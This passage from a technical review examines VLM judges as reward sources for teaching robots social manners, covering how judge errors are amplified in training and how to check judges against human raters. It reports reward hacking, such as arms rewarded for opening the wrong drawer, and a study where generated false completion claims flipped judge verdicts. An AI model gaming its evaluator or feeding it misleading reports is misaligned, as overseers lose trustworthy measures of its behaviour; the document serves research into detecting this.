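| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 |

With e = 0.2, even a unanimous preference appears as an 80% preference, so a direct comparison cannot produce a gap above log(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39. The time saving of 1.5 would then outweigh an offence that everybody objects to. Doubling the weight of the social reward would roughly correct the middle row, but it would still undervalue the serious offence (2.70 instead of 4.60) and slightly overvalue the trivial one.

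Real errors are probably spread less evenly than this. A judge is likely to reverse more labels on close calls than on obvious ones, which would damage the strong preferences less than the table suggests.

### Errors that recur in the same kind of scene

Suppose the judge labels nearly everything correctly but does not notice when two people are talking. The space between the colleagues looks wide enough to pass through, so the judge picks each path about half the time, and the fitted difference in reward approaches zero. The two paths then earn the same social reward, so the time penalty decides between them and the robot takes the shorter one. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the fitted difference from about 0.2 to about 0.02, but the estimate stays near zero.

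An agreement rate can't distinguish this judge from one that makes random errors. If conversations occur in a tenth of the pairs and the judge guesses on those, it gets 5% of all pairs wrong, the same as a judge that reverses 5% of its labels at random. But with random reversals, the fitted gap for the corridor is still 1.82 and the robot goes around the conversation, while the robot trained by the guessing judge drives through every conversation it meets. Many errors about distance and culture are also systematic. For example, a judge that overestimates how far away children are does so repeatedly.

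Some of the judge's errors depend on how the prompt is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns reward models that give the same robot behaviour contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction. A developer who tried many wordings would see the errors vary, but developers usually use one wording for every label. The error that comes with that wording then stays constant throughout training, and the policy learns it.

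A judge's errors can also be mostly of one kind. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for programs that operate computers, 88% of the judges' errors on one benchmark were false positives. The false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 on tasks longer than 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots, which were not enough to confirm that the whole task was done. A judge that sees only a few stills from the end of a long drive could miss an earlier intrusion in the same way.

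### Why training multiplies false positives

During training, the robot tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that score well. It can often use another route if the judge wrongly rejects an acceptable one. But if the judge wrongly approves a rude route, the robot is rewarded each time it takes that route, so it takes it more often.

Many training methods also penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. The best policy under such a rule has a known form:

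new share of a behaviour ∝ old share × exp(score ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β permits more change. The table applies this to the corridor with invented numbers. The untrained robot mostly blunders, and the judge overlooks the conversation.

| Behaviour | Judge's score | Share before training | Share after training, β = 0.5 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
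| Blocks the corridor | 0.1 | 80% | 47% | 0.2% |
| Goes behind a colleague | 0.9 | 10% | 29% | 73% |
| Drives between them | 0.8 | 10% | 24% | 27% |

The judge always scores the polite route above the rude one, but the rude route still becomes more than twice as common because both routes replace a behaviour that scores much lower. Much stronger training (β = 0.02) would reduce the rude route's share to below 1%. But if the judge scored the rude route even slightly above the polite one, stronger training would make the robot take the rude route almost every time.

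Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found this pattern in a robot arm that had to open the middle one of several drawers. Their main reward model, Robometer, judges success from eight frames of video. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training.

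| Source of the reward | Success (percentage points) | Wrong drawer (percentage points) | Average Robometer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +0.137 |
| RoboReward 8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 | +0.057 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 | +0.062 |
| Robometer on altered video | +14.1 | +1.9 | +0.127 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer and missed its difficulty recognising wrong-drawer failures. On the usual test of a reward model, it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because in most failures the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognise.

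The effect carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials per reward, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the untrained policy.

Luo and colleagues also predicted the effect before training, which is stronger evidence for their explanation than the drawer results alone. In a second task, the arm had to stack a particular cube on a block next to a decoy. They used the untrained policy's runs to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not raise it in the other two.

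The last row of the table shows their fix. They scored each run on re-rendered video in which every object the instruction did not mention was back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. It is hard to see how this would work for manners, because the offence is in how the robot moved around people, and there may be no displaced object to put back.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of language models trained on automatically checked tasks, draws on a theoretical result by Rad and colleagues. Let

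J = share of right answers approved − share of wrong answers approved.

According to the theory, wrong answers spread during training if J is negative and die out if it is positive. A judge that approves 90% of acceptable passes and 20% of unacceptable ones has a J of 0.7. If it also approves 95% of passes through conversations, J for those scenes is −0.05, and the theory predicts that such passes will spread despite the judge's good average. In *CriticHack*, failures as a whole became rarer under Robometer, as they should with a positive J, but one kind of failure became more common.

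### Earlier experiments with VLM rewards

Two studies from 2024 found similar problems with an older kind of VLM reward. The researchers used a network such as CLIP to turn the instruction and the robot's behaviour into lists of numbers, then used the similarity of the lists as the reward instead of asking the model a question.

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents this way in three games. Agents trained with their two VLM rewards scored 41% and 49% lower than an agent rewarded only for exploring new situations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to fetch a key, it earned rewards even for falling off cliffs. The similarity score was also a poor measure of whether steps happened in the right order. A social judge with this weakness might approve a robot that pushes past somebody and then waits, instead of waiting first.

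Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by taking a reward that was correct by design and either removing some of the deserved rewards or adding small undeserved ones. The undeserved rewards hurt learning more. The comparison is not quite even, because they added undeserved rewards to a percentage of the whole map but removed deserved ones from a percentage of the few places that had them. They also acknowledge that their tasks may exaggerate the harm because real rewards in them are very rare.

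Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, called such rewards "fuzzy", meaning that they roughly capture the task but miss details. In their simulation, an arm that had to close a window moved near it but never touched the handle. Another arm, which had to open a door, moved towards where its gripper would be if the door were already open. They adjust the reward using examples of true success and failure. A second policy, which ignores the VLM, can find the first successes. This method works for a door because a simulator can record whether it opened, but for manners the examples of success would have to come from people.

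Current VLMs that answer questions can fail in the same way. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut in place, using only a prompted VLM's verdicts on whether it had succeeded. The VLM often classified merely picking up the nut as success, so the arm collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. The researchers then used a few demonstrations to rewrite the prompt automatically, weighting the avoidance of false positives a hundred times as heavily as the recognition of true successes. They had to restart the prompt search several times because it could settle on a prompt that rejected everything.

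This strong preference for rejection works better for a task with a clear end than for moving through a crowded corridor. If the judge rejects every close pass, including those that people accept, the robot can do little except wait. It could then freeze in a doorway, which people would also mind.

### Accuracy and confidence

If errors do so much damage, more accurate judges should produce better robots. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models of different accuracy on three simulated tasks for robot arms. A model's accuracy on recorded runs correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. The researchers then trained a physical arm on two tasks and ran each policy 20 times. The error in the table is the average distance from the correct score on a scale from 1 to 5, measured on a separate benchmark.

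| Source of the reward | Average error | Success, moving a toy | Success, opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

With 20 runs, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 70%, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Still, a difference of about a quarter of a point in average error accompanied a large difference in what the robot learned, and the person's rewards worked best. Developers therefore have reason to care how closely a judge agrees with its raters. High average agreement is not sufficient, however, since RoboReward 8B had the lowest error of the 22 models in the benchmark and is one of the two reward models whose rewards trained the arm in *CriticHack* to open the wrong drawer.

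A developer can also accept only confident verdicts. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, had a robot arm learn from videos that another model had generated of the arm at work. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters decided which videos showed a success, and the arm's policy learned from those and from successful real runs. On 40 runs that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's plain yes-or-no answers compared with theirs as follows:

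| Human label | Model answered "success" | Model answered "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 7 |
| Failure | 8 | 10 |

Over a third of the runs that the model approved (8 of 23) were failures. Guo, Lee and colleagues therefore approved a video only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this reduced false positives substantially. The threshold probably rejects more good runs too, but that matters little with 500 generated videos per task to choose from.

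After two rounds, the arm's average success rate over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%. Learning only from successful real runs raised it to 75%. The paper's ablations varied the amount and source of the data but not the threshold, so they do not show how much of the gain came from stricter approval. A threshold also helps only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. If the judge fails to detect the conversation in the corridor, it may approve the path between the colleagues with 0.95 confidence.

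### Text that sways the judge

Developers often give the judge some text with the pictures, such as the robot's speed in VLM-Social-Nav. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (October 2026), Zhao and Yang tested what happens when such text is false. They showed judges clips in which a robot arm was losing progress on its task and added one line, supposedly from the robot's log, saying that the arm was advancing. They counted only clips that the judge had classified correctly from the frames alone, both in normal order and in reverse, which made it more likely that the original verdict rested on the visible movement.

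| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed by the false line | Reversed by a neutral line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 of 95 | 7 of 95 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 17 of 74 | 3 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 of 91 | 0 of 91 |

The false line therefore reversed more verdicts than the neutral line did, by 10 to 35 percentage points. The sets of clips differed between judges, and the effect on Gemini nearly disappeared on the 56 clips that all three had classified correctly.

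Zhao and Yang also imitated what a policy might learn to write if it earned rewards from the judge. Another model wrote eight claims that the task was complete, and the researchers kept the first one that changed the verdict and tested it again. These claims reversed 37 of Qwen's 73 correct verdicts, while unrelated log lines chosen the same way reversed 7. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

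A warning that the log might be wrong reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's reversals from 32 to 1. The warning also made accurate logs less helpful to Gemini and Qwen, the two judges tested for this. Zhao and Yang did not measure the effect on a policy's training. A navigation policy that controls only speed and direction cannot write a log line, so it cannot learn to influence the judge through one. A robot that also speaks or reports its intentions could learn to announce that it is giving way, if the judge receives these announcements and they raise the robot's score.

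### A student with the same errors as its teacher

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter language model had answered wrongly, treated its wrong answers as correct, and trained the same model by reinforcement learning to reproduce them. Earlier studies had suggested that such labels do little harm. Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were right, and removed those correct answers.

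With the remaining labels, the model earned 149% more reward during training than it did with correct labels, because it was already inclined to give those answers. It also became more confident, with entropy (a measure of how widely its probabilities are spread over possible outputs) 9% lower on average. Its accuracy on test problems was 8 to 10% lower than after training on correct labels. When the researchers mixed wrong labels with correct ones, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong labels grew, and they found no safe share.

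Labels drawn at random did even more harm, pushing accuracy below that of the untrained model. But a model can seldom guess a random number between 1 and 1,000, so its reward would presumably stay low and the developer would notice the problem. The reward looked excellent, however, when the labels were the model's own mistakes.

Distillation from a similar teacher is somewhat different, because the student robot model copies every answer and gets no extra reward for the ones it already favours. Where the teacher is right and the student is wrong, copying corrects the student. The 8 to 10% also doesn't show how large the effect on a robot would be, because all the maths labels were wrong, whereas the teacher's social verdicts are right much of the time.

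The mechanism should carry over where teacher and student share an error. If neither model detects conversations, the student's answers already match the teacher's on those scenes, so the training loss is low and training does not correct the error. Using a teacher from another company may not prevent this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before any training. It is unknown how similar GPT-4o's errors are to those of the Qwen student in the robot tests by Fang and colleagues. Measuring this would require comparing both models' answers with people's choices.

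### One judge for training and testing

After training, a developer has to find out whether the robot has become more considerate. It is tempting to ask the same judge, which is already set up and costs little. But its grade contains the errors that shaped the policy:

judge's approval rate = people's approval rate + false positives − false negatives,

with each term as a share of all runs. In the corridor example, suppose people approve only of going behind a colleague, while the judge approves of any score above 0.5. Before training, people approve of 10% of the runs and the judge of 20%. After strong training (β = 0.1), people approve of 73% and the judge of nearly 100%. The judge's report would contain no trace of the 27% of runs in which the robot drives through a conversation.

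The Robometer scores in *CriticHack* show the same problem in a real experiment. The average score rose by almost the same amount after training on Robometer (0.137) and after training on the altered video (0.127), but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points in one case and 1.9 in the other. The policies trained on the simulator's record ranked last by score, with a gain of only 0.062, although they opened the middle drawer at least as often as those trained on Robometer.

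Testing on new scenes solves part of the problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, faulty checks inflated the reward by 8.37 points, mainly on tasks the model had trained on. Testing in new corridors would similarly reveal whether a robot had learned the quirks of particular scenes, but not whether the judge overlooks conversations everywhere. A second VLM can catch errors specific to the first, but Robometer and RoboReward 8B both encouraged the same wrong-drawer failure, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

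### What has been measured for social behaviour

Researchers have measured judges' errors about social scenes directly, by comparing VLMs' judgments with people's, but the effects of those errors on a trained robot are mostly inferred from other work. False positives have misled policies in games and robot-arm tasks, the log lines were also about robot arms, and the study of a model's own mistakes used maths and database queries. The shrinking reward gap follows from arithmetic, but only if a judge's social errors are as random as the calculation assumes.

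The closest measurement of this effect in a social task comes from the pavement robot of Guo, Chen and colleagues. Reinforcement learning without the social reward made that robot cross forbidden ground more often. No VLM judged the robot, but a judge that never notices trespassing would be expected to have the same effect.

The size of the effect could differ for a judge of social appropriateness. A robot that chooses only among routes from a cautious planner has fewer ways to exploit an error than an arm that can move freely. But the errors would be harder to discover. Luo and colleagues could count wrong drawers because their simulator recorded every drawer's position, whereas a simulator does not record whether people in a corridor would have minded the robot's behavior.

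## Checking the judge against people and correcting it

A developer can only find out whether people would have minded a robot's behaviour by asking them. Asking about every verdict would defeat the purpose of using a VLM, but asking about a sample can show how often the VLM's verdicts match people's. The developer can then collect more human answers where they would correct the most errors.

### How many verdicts to check

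For a random sample, the number of cases needed is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²,

where p is the expected rate of agreement, E is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.0025 = 246 cases. With five raters per case, that makes 1,230 ratings, or about three and a half hours of work at ten seconds each. The cases should come from separate encounters, so that they are independent.

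This sample provides little information about rare errors. If serious violations make up 5% of scenes, it contains about 12 of them. Even if the judge objects to all 12, it could be missing up to 22% of such violations. If it approves 3 of the 12, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 9% to 53%. Narrowing that interval to 5 percentage points either way could again take 246 cases, this time all serious violations, and a random sample would need 4,920 scenes to include that many.

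A developer therefore has to look for serious cases separately. The developer can, for instance, search the robot's records for every drive in which it came within a metre of someone, passed between two people, or made somebody stop. The search shouldn't rely on the judge's verdicts, because the sample would then leave out the violations the judge overlooks. To calculate overall agreement, the developer weights the agreement rate for each group by how common that group is. If the judge agrees with people on 60% of serious cases and 90% of the others, its overall agreement is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%. The 60% is more useful for deciding whether to train a robot on the verdicts. Both figures can change as the policy learns new behaviour, so the developer has to repeat the check after training.

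### Sending doubtful comparisons to people

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, let a model label most comparisons and ask people about some of the doubtful ones. Their system, PrefVLM, trained simulated robot arms to open and close doors, drawers and windows, so its results do not concern manners. Its VLM is of the older kind that scores similarity, like CLIP. The procedure repeats four steps during training:

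1. The program takes two short clips of the robot and adds up the VLM's scores for the frames of each. It labels the clip with the higher total as better.
2. The reward model, which has learned from earlier labels, gives its own probability P that this clip is better. The program computes divergence = −log P.
3. If the divergence is low, the program keeps the label. If it is very high, the program reverses the label. It treats everything in between as uncertain and sends a random selection to people, up to a fixed budget.
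4. The people's labels help train the reward model and also adjust two small layers added to the VLM.

Suppose the divergence thresholds are 0.5 and 2.5. The program keeps a label if the reward model gives it a probability of 0.9 (divergence 0.11), may ask a person if the probability is 0.5 (divergence 0.69), and reverses the label if the probability is 0.05 (divergence 3.0).

PrefVLM performed as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE, a method that learns from human labels alone, did with 2,000. A VLM that had already adapted to a related task, such as closing a door before closing a drawer, needed only 500. When Ghosh and colleagues asked people about randomly chosen comparisons instead of uncertain ones, the robots did worse, but still better than PEBBLE with the same number of labels.

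PrefVLM also trains its VLM to identify which action the robot took between two successive images. Without this training, the success rate rose and then fell, because people had labelled behaviour from an early policy and the robot's behaviour had since changed. A VLM that judges social appropriateness could become outdated for the same reason if people correct it only at the start of training.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, ROVED, which keeps this procedure but lets either a person or a large VLM answer the doubtful comparisons. ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50 to 80% fewer of these answers, and with 75 to 90% fewer when the model reused what it had learned on one task for another. If a large VLM gives the answers, the developer needs no human labels, but then nothing checks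 the reward against what people think.

These savings may be smaller with real raters. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, point out that many preference-learning systems replace the human rater with a program that reads the true reward from the simulator. Such a program is always consistent, but two people asked about the corridor might well disagree.

### Errors the judge is sure of

Asking people only about doubtful cases leaves the judge's confident errors uncorrected. PrefVLM measures doubt by how far the VLM's label departs from the reward model's prediction, but the reward model has learned largely from the VLM. If the VLM's labels never take conversations into account, the reward model's predictions won't either. Both will then rate driving between the colleagues as fine, and no person will see the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used the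 filter without human labels. Success barely improved, and they concluded that the filter had amplified the VLM's errors. The confidence threshold in VLAW has the same weakness.

In an invented example, a judge labels 10,000 comparisons. It mislabels 500 with high confidence because it misses a conversation. It has low confidence in another 1,000 and mislabels 400 of those, and it labels the rest correctly. If people answer the 1,000 low-confidence comparisons, agreement rises from 91% to 95%, but the 500 errors from missed conversations remain.

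If people instead answer 800 of the doubtful comparisons and 200 chosen at random from the 9,000 confident ones, agreement rises slightly less, to about 94%. But the 200 confident verdicts will include about 11 errors, all in scenes where people are talking, and a developer who reads them will probably notice the pattern. The developer can then search for more such scenes and correct the verdicts on them together.

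Wu and colleagues address a different problem. A VLM often declines to choose between clips that look alike, which wastes the query. Their program therefore predicts whether the VLM will answer, and ranks each pair by

priority = chance of an answer × expected information from the answer.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks, the full system succeeded about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F. The full system also used a different prompt, because with RL-VLM-F's prompt the VLM's preference depended partly on the order of the clips and often went to the later one. The new prompt has the VLM analyse each clip separately before comparing them.

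This selection could be harmful when teaching a robot manners. Two clips of a robot passing between people may look almost identical even though the people are talking in only one of them. The program would tend to skip that pair, although a person's answer would be especially valuable there. A developer could instead use the same prediction to send people the pairs that the VLM probably can't answer.

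### Asking for explanations where people disagree

In GRACE, Doğan and colleagues seek human input when people are likely to disagree about a scene, not when the model is unsure. A classifier uses a list of scene features, such as the number of people present, to predict whether raters would agree. If it predicts agreement, the system keeps the language model's expected score for each household action. If it predicts disagreement, the system prompts a person for an explanation, such as "there is a child next to the robot". It codes the explanation on up to seven scales (safe or dangerous, busy or available, and so on), and a small network combines the result with the language model's scores.

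The classifier works poorly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of scene, was at best 0.64 on MannersDB and 0.56 on MannersDB+, compared with 0.50 for guessing. People did no better than guessing when asked whether others would agree about a scene (0.50 and 0.45). The labels are part of the problem, since MannersDB+ has only about three ratings per scene, which can agree or disagree by chance.

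The explanations themselves helped. The table compares predictions with individual raters' scores from MannersDB+. The error is the root-mean-square error on the five-point scale.

| Source of the predicted score | Error | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Small network fitted to human scores, no language model | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, corrected using human scores | 1.21 | 0.47 |
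| GPT-4o, corrected using human scores and explanations | 1.09 | 0.57 |

The last two rows leave out ratings without a usable explanation, so they are only roughly comparable with the first two. Even so, more than half of the improvement over GPT-4o seems to come from fitting a network to human scores, which works about as well without a language model. Adding the explanations improves the results further, but each explanation was written by the person whose score the system was predicting, and a comment that the robot is too close nearly reveals the score.

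GRACE would also miss some of the judge's worst errors. GPT-4o's correlation with raters was only 0.35 in scenes where people agreed, barely higher than the 0.32 in scenes where they didn't. If nearly everyone objects to a robot driving through a conversation, GRACE would probably classify the scene as certain and keep the model's score, even if the model rated the robot's behavior as appropriate.

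### Retraining a small model on human answers

A developer can train the judge on human answers instead of correcting its verdicts one at a time. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *E-SocialNav* with a model of 2.7 billion parameters and only 265 images. Each image came with a five-turn conversation about what was visible, what the people would do next and how the robot should act. Training first adjusted only the part of the model that connects images to language.

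The next stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each question, the preferred answer was the annotator's, such as "stop, wait for clear path". The rejected answer was an altered version, such as "continue straight". Training reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer))),

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the gap between the two answers counts. (The usual form of DPO also compares both probabilities with those of the model before this stage.) The altered answers cost no extra human judgement, but they also contain no new human opinion. They only teach the model to keep further away from answers that contradict the annotator.

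| Model | Correct action, out of 60 test images |
|---|---|
| Claude (version not given) | 25 |
| Small model, first stage only | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 27 |
| Social-LLaVA, fine-tuned | 29 |
| Small model, both stages | 33 |

The small model also answered about eleven times as fast as GPT-4o, at 2.4 images per second. Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because a difference of six images out of 60 could be chance. AutoSpatial's gain from 72 human-written scenes is better evidence that a few human answers can help.

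A model trained on human answers also learns the annotators' habits. In one failure, the small model answered "stop" where the annotation was to turn left slowly, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to a conservative bias in human annotation. A judge with this bias would reward a robot for stopping too often, and checking the judge against more answers from the same annotators might not reveal the problem.

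### Learning from ratings of whole drives

A still image can't show that a robot followed somebody too closely for ten seconds, so Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of entire drives and fitted a small network, SN26, to those ratings in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. Raters watched each drive from above, read a description of the robot's errand and moved a slider from "extremely bad" (0) to "extremely good" (1). Of the 4,427 original recordings, 182 came from real robots and the rest from simulators, which can show dangerous driving without putting anyone at risk.

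The study also included a check on the raters. Each survey contained 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers dropped 15 of the 49 participants for not answering all of these questions, and another 12 for contradicting themselves or departing too far from the group's average. That left 22 raters and 4,402 of the 6,481 ratings. Removing careless raters makes the data more reliable, but someone who consistently disagrees with the group may have different manners rather than be careless. Checking a judge only against the remaining raters would overstate how well it agrees with people like those who were dropped.

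SN26 receives the robot's position and speed, its distance from people and objects, and any collisions. It also receives ten numbers describing the errand, such as its urgency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates these numbers from a written description of the errand but does not rate the driving. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with people's scores on test drives. A negative value means people tended to give lower scores when the measure was higher.

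| Measure | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 |
| Robot reached its goal | 0.366 |
| Shortest distance to a person | 0.009 |

The last row does not mean that distance is unimportant. Extra distance hardly matters once the robot is several metres away, and this type of correlation cannot capture that levelling off. A rank correlation gives 0.397. With 211 test drives, the 95% confidence interval for SN26 runs from about 0.74 to 0.84, so its lead over the hand-made measures is clear.

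On the 0-to-1 scale, SN26's average error was 0.16 against single ratings but only 0.05 against the average ratings of the control drives, so much of the larger error probably reflects differences between people. SN26 also responded sensibly to the robot's errand in constructed examples, accepting closer passes from a robot looking for a fire extinguisher than from one carrying a deadly virus. But removing the urgency and speed estimates raised its error on the test drives only from 0.160 to 0.162.

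A developer could run SN26 alongside a VLM judge and ask people about the drives on which the two disagree. This could expose errors about distance or speed that the VLM makes with high confidence, which a check based on the VLM's confidence would miss. It wouldn't help with the two colleagues in the corridor, because SN26's input doesn't indicate whether people are talking to each other. The ratings also cover only small indoor spaces, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues have not yet used SN26 to train a policy.

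### Predicting one person's rating

All the methods so far except GRACE aim at a shared standard. An average works well when people differ only slightly, but it can suit nobody when they split into two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose half the residents of a building want a robot to announce itself and pass at once, and the other half want it to wait silently until they notice it. Each half gives its favourite a 5 and the other option a 1, so both options average 3. If everyone gives 3.2 to creeping past silently, that option has the highest average, though it is nobody's favourite. It may be a reasonable compromise in a corridor where both kinds of people are present, but it is the wrong choice in a private flat, where the only resident would prefer one of the other two.

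*StARS* predicts each person's rating with a method from recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In simplified form,

predicted rating = what the scene's features suggest for this action + how well the scene fits this rater's tastes + the rater's leniency + the scene's general level + a constant.

The model represents each rater's tastes as a short list of numbers. People who have rated scenes similarly get similar lists, so one person's ratings help predict another's.

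| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per rater | Correlation, scene only | Correlation, with personal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MannersDB+ | 444 | 21 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| SocNav1 | 12 | 773 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The correlations are those of the most accurate model on each dataset. Doğan and colleagues give 9,238 as the number of annotators for MannersDB+, but *StARS* gives it as the number of annotations. Personal ratings helped much more on MannersDB+, where the scene alone predicted little. About 21 ratings per person were enough for a large gain, and accuracy improved fastest when the model had the least data.

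Some of the gain may come from learning that one rater is generous and another strict, rather than from learning their tastes. That difference doesn't change which action either of them likes best. The training data could also include other people's ratings of the same scene, which the scene-only models could not use in the same way. A robot has no earlier ratings from a stranger in a corridor, so the method suits homes and offices where the robot meets the same people every day.

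### A separate panel and blind comparisons

After correcting the judge and training the robot, the developer needs a test that does not depend on that judge. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) used such a test for legged robots, though the goal was a particular gait rather than socially appropriate behavior. A language model writes a reward program, a robot trains on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro describes what is wrong with the resulting movement so that the next program can be better. For the final test, the researchers used three other VLMs, measurements from the simulator and human comparisons.

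The three VLMs rated posture and limb coordination from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had trained the robot. ROOT averaged 4.14 over seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier method. But the panel's ratings did not always match the measurements:

| Task and training method | Panel's score | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trot, ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% |
| Trot, Language2Reward | 4.61 | 9.8% |
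| Trot, LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% |
| Sideways crawl, ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Sideways crawl, Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |

Sadikoglu and colleagues take LAPP's high scores as a warning that VLM ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because trotting accuracy is the product of four components, including speed. A robot that moved its legs well at the wrong speed would also have low accuracy.

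For three of the tasks, people watched pairs of videos in random order, without method names, and chose the one that better matched the description. When they had a preference, they chose ROOT 51 to 63% of the time, including for the sideways crawl, where another method had higher measured accuracy. Sadikoglu and colleagues don't state how many comparisons they collected. At 95% confidence, it takes about 57 comparisons to distinguish 63% from an even split and about 9,600 to distinguish 51%.

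The same test would suit a social robot. Raters could watch clips of the robot from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and choose the clip where it behaves more considerately. Human comparisons would matter more than they did for ROOT, because no simulator measurement could replace them.

### What each method catches

Some errors need few human ratings or none. A lidar, as in G2-Nav, can correct distances without asking anyone. For the rest, the amount of human work depends on the kind of error:

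| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of verdicts | Common errors, including confident ones | Rare violations | About 246 cases, ideally with several raters each |
| Separate sample of serious cases | Approval of serious violations | Kinds of violation that the search does not look for | Up to 246 more cases |
| People answer doubtful comparisons | Errors where the model is unsure | Confident errors | 500 to 1,000 labels per robot-arm task |
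| People explain disputed scenes | A single score applied to people who disagree | Errors where people agree but the model is wrong | About 9,200 ratings for training, then an explanation per disputed scene |
| Training on human answers | Recurring errors in scenes like the examples | The annotators' own biases | 265 images with written conversations |
| Metric fitted to rated drives | Errors about distance, speed and collisions | Conversations, gestures and faces | About 6,500 ratings, a third of them unused |
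| Predicting each person's rating | Averages that do not suit the individual | Preferences of strangers | About 21 ratings per person, from several hundred people |
| Panel of other VLMs | Errors peculiar to the training judge | Errors that the VLMs share | None |
| Blind human comparisons | Behaviour that people dislike, whatever the judges' scores | Small differences and rare violations | About 60 comparisons for a clear preference, thousands for a slight one |

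For most developers, the two samples are the best place to start, because they show whether the judge needs correcting and in which scenes. The developer should keep these 246 cases out of any later training, because a judge trained on them will agree with people on them more often even if it judges new scenes no better than before.
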